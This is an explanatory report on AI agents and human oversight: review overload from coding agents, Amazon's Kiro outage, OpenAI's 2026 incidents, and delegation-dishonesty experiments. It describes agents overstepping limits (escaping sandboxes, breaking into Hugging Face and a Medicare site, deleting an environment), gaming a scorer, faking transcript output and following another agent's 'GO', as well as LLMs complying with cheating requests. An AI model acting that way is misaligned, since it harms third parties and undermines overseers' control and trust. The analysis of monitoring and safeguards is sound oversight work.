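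The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers who were active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. AI tools probably do not account for the whole rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI tools multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

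The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people did not reach the number by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were longer.

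### What happens when changes double and reviewing hours do not

Suppose a team of ten developers works 400 hours a week and submits 50 changes. A colleague spends half an hour on each, which takes 25 hours in total. The team then adopts agents and submits 100 changes a week, but still has 25 hours for review. It can respond in several ways:

- Reviewers give each change 15 minutes instead of 30.
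- Reviewers keep to half an hour, and 50 more changes join the queue every week. After ten weeks, 500 are waiting, and a new one will wait another ten weeks for its turn.
- Reviewers read 50 changes properly, and the other 50 go through unread.

If the changes also grow from 35 lines to 61, review time under the first option falls from about 51 seconds per line to about 15. To keep spending 51 seconds per line, the team would need 87 hours of review a week, more than a fifth of its working time.

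Waiting can become a problem even if reviewers have enough hours. Suppose changes reach a single reviewer at random times and vary in difficulty. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a change, where *b* is the share of time the reviewer is busy:

average wait = average review time × b ÷ (1 − b)

If each review takes half an hour and the reviewer is busy 45% of the time, a change waits about 25 minutes for review. If the number of changes doubles, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the wait rises to four and a half hours. The reviewer is still keeping up, but colleagues now have a reason to look for ways to avoid review.

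All three responses seem to have occurred at the company. The share of pull requests reviewed by a colleague fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a colleague fell from about 39% to about 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume shows roughly where the extra work went.

| What a colleague did | Per 100 pull requests before | Out of the 310 that replaced them |
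|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore did more reviews in total than before, including more reviews with comments. But the number of changes that no colleague looked at grew about ninefold. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to criticise. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, and the extra approvals probably did not all receive the same attention.

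Overall waiting times fell in 2026 because fewer changes went through careful review, so the drop does not show that reviewers had caught up. During 2025, the time taken by the slowest tenth of merged changes rose to 66 hours or more from start to finish, before falling in 2026. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 114 hours at the peak and about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company had also begun to let some pull requests pass with an AI review and automatic approval.

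Other organisations show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, though it was only about half even before coding agents came into use.

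Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI. This fits the finding from the single company, where AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers who run short of time apparently read everything less closely, so human-written code also loses some of the protection that review provides.

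### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as nearly flat. The share that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and the data support that, because if the agents had been producing code that broke the product every day, somebody would have had to revert it.

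The merge rate shows little beyond that. Like a low override rate, a high merge rate can simply mean that reviewers have stopped reading.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after customers or colleagues have run into a fault. But a percentage can hide growth in the total, and customers are affected by the total. A company that undoes 2% of its changes has 20 reverts when it makes 1,000 changes and 62 when it makes 3,100. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers checked for this and found that developers followed their AI-labelled changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often. They also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so these developers were mostly just busier. The check could not link a fix to the lines it repaired, and it missed repairs by other developers.

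None of these measures can detect a fault that has not yet caused trouble. Knight Capital's broken Power Peg function caused no trouble for seven years, and a count of reverts would not have revealed it. The measures would also miss code that works but that nobody at the company understands. The records do not include security holes, outages or the effort of changing the code later, so the study does not show whether lighter review did lasting damage. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

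### Amazon's disputed outages

A record of outages would help fill this gap, but companies rarely publish one. Amazon's experience became public through reports in the Financial Times, and the company disputes much of their content.

The earlier dispute concerns an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. GeekWire reported both accounts. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

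In February 2026 Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened in another part of Amazon.

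These accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, but blames the permissions that allowed it to, which would be a failure of system-level control. Amazon points out that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that is a reason to give an agent narrower permissions. Reviewing pull requests would not have helped if the agent was changing a live system directly. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, which added human approval where the harm had occurred.

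The second dispute began on 10 March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site. One had stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times quoted a briefing note for an engineering meeting as describing a "trend of incidents" and listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (reprinted in Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). According to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), the newspaper also reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, but Amazon told her that no such requirement existed.

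Amazon repeated the denial in a public statement, calling reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools "false". It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not specify which.

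*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper said it had seen two versions of the document and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Internal documents reported by other outlets describe a broader measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes it as 90 days of extra precautions for about 335 critical retail systems, which Treadwell called "controlled friction". Amazon could have introduced a temporary rule for everyone who changes the payment system and still truthfully denied introducing one specifically for people who use AI.

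It is therefore wrong to cite the sign-off rule as established fact, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* does. The public evidence shows only that a briefing note reportedly contained such a rule and that Amazon denies having one. It also doesn't show how many of the outages AI caused.

The better-supported details are also more useful. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a news summary, reports that some of the failures involved changes that should have needed two people's authorisation, but the requirement was missing or staff had bypassed it. If so, Amazon's trouble was partly that its existing approval process failed. The engineer with the outdated wiki is a good argument for a knowledgeable reviewer, because a colleague who had worked on that system might have known that the page was wrong. A sign-off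 rule would send such questions to the right people, but they are the smallest group of reviewers and would receive most of the extra work.

### Tests, staged release and rollback

A company can also control how finished code reaches customers instead of having people read more code. *Automatic tests* run the program on cases with known answers before anyone merges a change. In a *staged release*, a small share of customers gets the new version first. A *rollback* restores the previous version.

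| Method | Works well against | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a colleague | A change with the wrong purpose, or one that conflicts with how the system is really used | Small faults in long changes |
| Automatic tests | New code that breaks something which used to work | Any situation without a test |
| Staged release | Frequent faults with quick, visible effects | Rare faults and slow ones |
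| Rollback | Further harm from a fault that someone has noticed | Harm already done to data, payments or customers |

Repeating tests takes almost no effort, so testing can handle double the volume far better than human review can. But the agent often writes the tests, which can then contain the same misunderstanding as its code. Suppose a retailer accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and an agent takes this to mean 30 days after the order. It writes code that counts from the order date and a test that expects this. The test passes, and the retailer refuses returns that its policy allows. A person who wrote the expected answer from the returns policy would have caught the mistake without reading the code. Reviewing the tests may therefore be a better use of reviewers' limited time than reviewing the program, at least where people can state the right answers in advance.

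Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders an hour and a faulty update blocks one order in ten. If every customer gets the update at once and staff need an hour to react, the shop loses 10,000 orders. If a staged release gives the update to 1% of customers first, the shop loses 100 of their roughly 1,000 orders in that hour, which is enough to trigger an alarm. A fault that blocks one order in 10,000 would affect only about one order every ten hours at that stage, so it would probably go undetected and reach everyone.

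Rollback works only if staff notice the fault and can undo its effects. The documents in Briefly's summary mention corrupted data that took hours to repair, and restoring the old code would not have fixed that data. Rollback can also make matters worse if staff misjudge the cause, as Knight's technicians did when they removed the working code from seven servers.

Tests and a quick rollback are probably enough for a change to the wording of a help page, and a colleague's half-hour is better spent reviewing a change to payments or access rights. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human approval, and track the code that people no longer review. The company they studied had instead set a target for output, and its headline figure did not show that people were reviewing less.

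### Whether overseeing agents wears down skill

Even a well-chosen half-hour of review achieves little if the reviewer can no longer judge the code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current practice leads to this, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Programmers who delegate their work lose practice at looking for evidence, comparing solutions and learning how a system behaves, just as Bainbridge's plant operators lost practice at their own work.

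Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that could not have arisen with the machines Bainbridge wrote about. AI companies use people's reactions to train their models. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and tidy plans, a company that treats approval as a sign of good work may train its agents to produce more of them, whether or not the underlying work is sound. The paper does not measure this effect.

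For programmers, they rely heavily on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which shares an author, Passi, with their own paper. It reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size first spent a long time working out the agent's code, because "I didn't write it." Another complained of having to reread the whole change each time the agent fixes a problem, since the agent may have altered other parts.

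The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Besides trusting plans and test results, many skimmed the output for anything odd, and some deferred to the agent in the areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit", but a newcomer to a language can't judge much more than that. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can easily make the same mistake.

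Dhanorkar and colleagues see this as the only practical way to supervise something that produces more than a person can read, not as laziness. But one participant, whose software other teams depend on, still read and approved every line because colleagues would ask him in meetings exactly how it worked. Many participants also gave agents small tasks so that each result would be easy to check.

These interviews are good evidence that developers are less familiar with code they did not write, but they are not evidence that the developers' skills had declined, which would require testing the same people over time. The participants were experienced, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Some of the other evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is less directly relevant, such as early findings on brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The argument is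 plausible, and it would be unwise to wait for proof before keeping a few people in practice, but nobody has yet shown how much of their ability to review code programmers lose, or how fast.

### What the remedies would cost

Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction, which could mean that reviewers record their own judgement at consequential points before they see the agent's recommendation. Rotation could mean alternating between working with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also want everyone to do the underlying work unaided at regular intervals, and managers to drop volume targets that discourage careful reading.

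As with Bainbridge's remedies, the natural objection is the amount of staff time required. The paper does not answer this directly but addresses three other objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that better-behaved agents will not need overseers.

The team of ten gives a sense of the size. Before it had agents, it spent 375 hours a week writing 50 changes, or 7.5 hours each, plus half an hour of review. With agents it writes 100 changes in the same time, or 3.75 hours each. Suppose it now reviews these longer changes at the old pace per line, which takes about 0.87 hours each, and every developer also works without the agent for four hours a week:

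360 hours ÷ (3.75 + 0.87) ≈ 78 changes with agents

40 hours ÷ (7.5 + 0.5) = 5 changes without them

The team would complete 83 changes a week instead of 100, losing about a third of what it had gained from the agents but still producing far more than the original 50. The objection is therefore true but not decisive on these assumptions. It becomes stronger if only one or two people know the system well enough to review it, since the extra hours must come from them and hiring someone else will not help for months.

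It is also stronger in a company that rewards merged pull requests. A manager there would see output fall from 100 to 83 but would have no figure for the faults the extra reading prevented.

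## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the managers' response

Code reviewers receive an agent's finished work, but when AI companies train and test their models, they run thousands of agents mainly to get scores, and often nobody reads what a particular agent did. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running this way broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI had records of both break-ins but took about eight weeks to discover the first and nine days to discover the second.

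### Thousands of agents and no approvals

The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on this test in July, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

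OpenAI meant each agent to work in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from other agents. No person approved each agent's actions. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it applies when customers use its models, so that the test scores would reflect the most the models could do. Its staff therefore relied on limits on what the agents could reach, security alerts, and the ability to stop the test.

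About 1,200 agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the program was less strict than the agents believed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

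### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident in August, with times for the main events.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know what it meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
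| 5 July | An internal service that supplied software to the agents had failed under their activity | Responders found that it had been taken over, shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
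| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases and told Hugging Face |

At Knight Capital, staff had generally not read the emails that warned of the fault. OpenAI's responders did better on 27 June. They investigated the alert, found the right test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the test continued. An engineer on call may have thought that strange network traffic was normal for a hacking test.

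Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. These failures have different remedies. On 27 June, people had the alert and the explanation but no rule requiring them to stop, so more alerts would not have helped. On 5 July, the responders knew that agents had gained control of the service, but their leaders did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. They treated the incident as a fault in the service and repaired it. OpenAI resumed testing two days later, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

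Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI reported some stolen login details and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI might have recognised its agents three days earlier if it had compared its 5 July findings with Hugging Face's evidence on 17 July.

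Stopping the agents also took more than one decision. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version.

### The break-in at Medicare

The Australian case came first but surfaced later. On 18 June, early in the morning of 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released on 23 November:

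1. By 12 August, up to 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
2. On 10 September, 29 days after that, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. It used an address for security tip-offs from the public.
3. Staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later.
4. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

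The agent had read public and non-public files and written a small test file to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that investigators were also examining whether the agent had interacted with three other government systems.

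OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in from the day it happened, but nobody looked at it until the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of billions of past runs. Without that attack, the break-in might still be unknown. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but it apparently learned of the break-in only from OpenAI's email.

The 29 days are harder to excuse than the 54, because by 12 August OpenAI only had to decide to write to the Australian government, which required no better technology. Meanwhile, another agent or a criminal could still have used the weakness. OpenAI may have wanted to confirm the facts first, but Services Australia could have started checking the website with very little information.

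### Which controls were missing

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the Hugging Face attack. Its agents write out their reasoning as they work, and another AI model can read this *chain of thought* and alert staff to signs of cheating or intrusion. OpenAI used such monitoring for many training runs and for most of its own programmers' work with agents, but not for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

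That estimate probably overstates the monitors' effectiveness, because OpenAI had improved them after studying this incident. It also assumes that an alert leads someone to stop the agents. Still, there was little reason to leave these tests unmonitored. Unlike a safeguard that blocks hacking, a monitor that only alerts staff need not distort a measurement of hacking ability.

Other controls were in place but badly set up. OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet but connected them to a shared service that could reach it. Many agents used the same login for that service, although OpenAI wanted to keep them apart. The internet restriction applied to each sandbox but not to everything the sandbox depended on, much as Citigroup's block on oversized orders applied only to orders that took a certain route.

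The choice of tasks contributed to the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that a model had solved before. The agents had large reasoning budgets and rarely gave up. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, as a manager would expect of any employee given an impossible assignment.

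Clearer written limits would have helped only in part. The reasoning OpenAI published in August shows that some agents knew they were going too far, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent with no authority to approve the attack posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others refused to take part.

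Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Some of these breaches may have gone undisclosed for three months or more, longer than in the Medicare case. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The problem at both companies was that they tested hacking ability where their agents could reach real organisations.

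### Could people have approved each action?

With hindsight, the attack looks small enough for people to review. At 30 seconds for each of the 17,000 events that Hugging Face reconstructed, the work would take about 142 hours, or six people working eight hours a day for the three days of the attack. But nobody knew beforehand which agents would attack. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each took 500 actions:

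20,000 × 500 = 10 million actions

10 million × 30 seconds ≈ 83,000 hours

That is a week's work for more than 2,000 people. If those reviewers tired as quickly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would also approve most of the dangerous actions.

An automatic check could send people only the suspicious actions, as auto mode does when it escalates. In Anthropic's test on ordinary programming, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 10 million harmless actions would produce 40,000 false alarms. Each might take five minutes to investigate, so reviewing them all would occupy more than 80 people for a week. A hacking test would probably produce far more false alarms, because nearly everything in it resembles an attack.

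The investigators' experience suggests that even this is optimistic. They received about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false output, because agents were experimenting with ways to make one command look like another. The tests were small and easy to spot, and OpenAI says the agents did not alter the logs its monitors read. But a person who had to approve commands from such a transcript would still need a way to know that it was genuine.

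### Decisions that a person could have kept

Far fewer decisions determined whether the attack could happen, and people had time to make them properly:

- whether to run a model this capable without monitoring;
- whether the test environment may connect, even indirectly, to the internet;
- whether a test continues after staff trace a security alert to it;
- whether it restarts after agents have taken control of an internal system;
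- whether to delay telling an organisation that agents have broken into its systems.

These might come up a few dozen times a year, and a wrong answer does serious harm. I would block the use of other people's passwords outright instead of adding it to the list of actions that need approval, because an agent taking this test has no good reason to access Hugging Face with a stranger's login.

People decided to let the test continue on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July, so assigning a decision to a person is not enough. The person deciding on the restart needed to know what the internal team had seen in May, and should not have been someone waiting for the test results. It would also have helped to require a written explanation of how the agents had gained control and why they could not do so again. With a week's delay, OpenAI would have lost some test results, a small loss compared with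 what followed.

### What the companies changed

The table gives the status of each measure at its latest announcement.

| Measure | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Done | OpenAI in August and September; Anthropic's riskier training in summer |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning | Partly done | OpenAI requires it for training and tests in which its strongest models use tools; it promises to cover all work with tools |
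| Pausing after a severe alert | Done, as a rule for staff | Responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody responds | Promised | OpenAI is developing it |
| Clear authority to stop or restart a run | Promised | OpenAI is revising its incident plan |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Promised | Anthropic and OpenAI, September |
| External auditor and board committee | Promised | White House accord, 29 September |
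| A *safety case* before each training run | Proposed | A documented argument that the system is safe enough |

The 30-minute rule is the most useful change because tests now pause, at least after the most severe alerts, unless staff dismiss the alert within 30 minutes of being notified. In June, the test continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert, so under the new rule the tests would have paused by about 13:03, before the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys at 14:43.

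The rule might also have stopped the test on 27 June, since the responders had found that the activity was real. However, OpenAI did interrupt its hacking tests in early July, then restarted them too soon. The rules for restarting tests matter at least as much as the rules for stopping them, but OpenAI has described the restart rules in much less detail.

OpenAI's training pauses show the same difficulty. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the largest planned run resumed on 28 August. On 20 September another agent got past internet restrictions during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet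 curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The new controls did not prevent another escape, but this time OpenAI disclosed it within about five days.

A safety case would require managers to write down the assumptions they are relying on. For the July tests, they would have had to argue that the agents could not reach the internet or each other. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, so the safety case could well have passed review in June. It would have been most useful if it had also listed the findings that would invalidate it. The discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over a shared service would then have ended permission to run the tests, and someone would have had to make the argument again before 7 July.

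Outside evaluators could check such arguments, depending on their access and the terms of the investigation. In METR's investigation, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credit. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and test the planned remedies.

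Evaluators embedded in a company would see problems before an attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026). An evaluator might have made a difference in July if they had seen the late-May observations and could take them to the board, but not if they had seen only finished safety reports.

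The voluntary White House accord, which President Trump signed with six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). OpenAI already had a board-level committee overseeing safety and security in July, so the accord's committee requirement is unlikely to change much there unless staff must bring the committee alerts like the one on 27 June. An auditor could find those alerts by comparing the security log with the record of what staff stopped.

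### Who answered for the incidents

OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company, though its wording varied. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed there was no malicious intent.

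An Australian Senate inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. On 6 October Kwon apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." He promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future. It had notified more than 100 organisations by then, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

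This does not settle who inside OpenAI should have stopped the test. The technical report mentions the advice of on-call staff on 27 June, and they could easily end up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. Managers, who had more time and authority, chose to run the test without monitors and gave on-call staff no clear rule for this kind of alert.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026). Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and by 1 December its government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. The government has considered requiring companies to report such breaches, which Kwon said OpenAI would support.

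If companies had been required to report a breach within three days of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI in mid-August instead of on 10 September. But the deadline would not have started during the eight weeks when nobody read the agent's record, and a company that searches its records less thoroughly would have less to report. A reporting law would therefore also need to require companies to monitor their agents.

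## Experiments on delegating to machines and checking them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a high score on a test, a goal their managers had set. So much else went wrong that it is hard to tell how much the goal mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as how a person instructs a machine or how good a reviewer's advice is.

### Ten die rolls and four ways to report them

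In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a chance to lie for small sums of money. Each participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

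| Method | What the participant did | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own report | Entered each result | 152 | 95% |
| Rules | Chose the number to report for each side of the die | 142 | about 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | 150 | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% |

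In a second study of 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. The people who delegated were about as honest as those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can earn the same money without asking for a false report, and can claim not to have known how the program would earn it.

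The explanation is plausible, but the studies do not prove it. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated regardless of the method. People apparently took advantage of a vague method without seeking one out. Answers to questions about guilt and responsibility at the end of each study showed no clear pattern.

The 15% also depends partly on the design of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. The result held when the researchers changed the labels and when they measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls. Still, the comparison between 95% and 75% is easier to interpret, because people in both groups had to enter the right numbers to be honest and wrong ones to cheat.

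### Human agents refused more often than machines

In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, based on what participants said they wanted. There was no evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human agent to.

Human agents complied with requests for full cheating far less often than the language models did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them extra for reporting what the instructor wanted. In this study and a later one about tax, human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of these requests. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

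In the tax study, participants earned some income and reported it, and a 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting reduced the donation. The four models complied less often in this study, with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, so they asked for slightly more cheating from machines.

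The researchers then tried three safeguards: a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting it. They placed each in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating with any of the safeguards. In the die-roll task, the other three models still mostly cheated unless the explicit ban came at the end of the request.

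This result is inconvenient for an organisation because it would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and add a ban to requests from people who may not want one. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently, and an organisation would have to test the model it uses.

If the pattern holds for newer systems, a company that replaces clerks with software may lose some employees who would have refused a bad instruction. Employees don't always provide that protection, though. Cigna's medical directors could have refused to sign denials in bulk, but according to ProPublica, many of them signed.

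### How far a die roll represents a firm

Suppose the manager of the refund desk tells the software to cut refund costs by 10%. She has not asked it to refuse valid claims and may not want it to, but if it does, she meets her target and nobody can point to an improper instruction. naviHealth's reported target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast did not mention denying care either. If the manager had to approve each refusal, she would have to refuse a customer after seeing the photograph of the broken item, which is more like typing in a false number.

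The comparison has limits. Participants knew that lying was the only way to earn more than 35 cents. A refund manager can also save money honestly, for example by fixing the packaging that lets items break, so she may really not know how the software meets the target. Participants also had at most 25 cents to gain, and they had no colleagues, auditors or career to consider. A manager's bonus is a stronger temptation, but she has more to lose if someone finds out.

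The percentages therefore do not carry over to companies, but the effect may run in the same direction. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. They also mention rental software that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price fixing.

In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports, which is closer to how a company buys software. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A manager who compares two refund systems only by how much each has saved could also choose the dishonest one.

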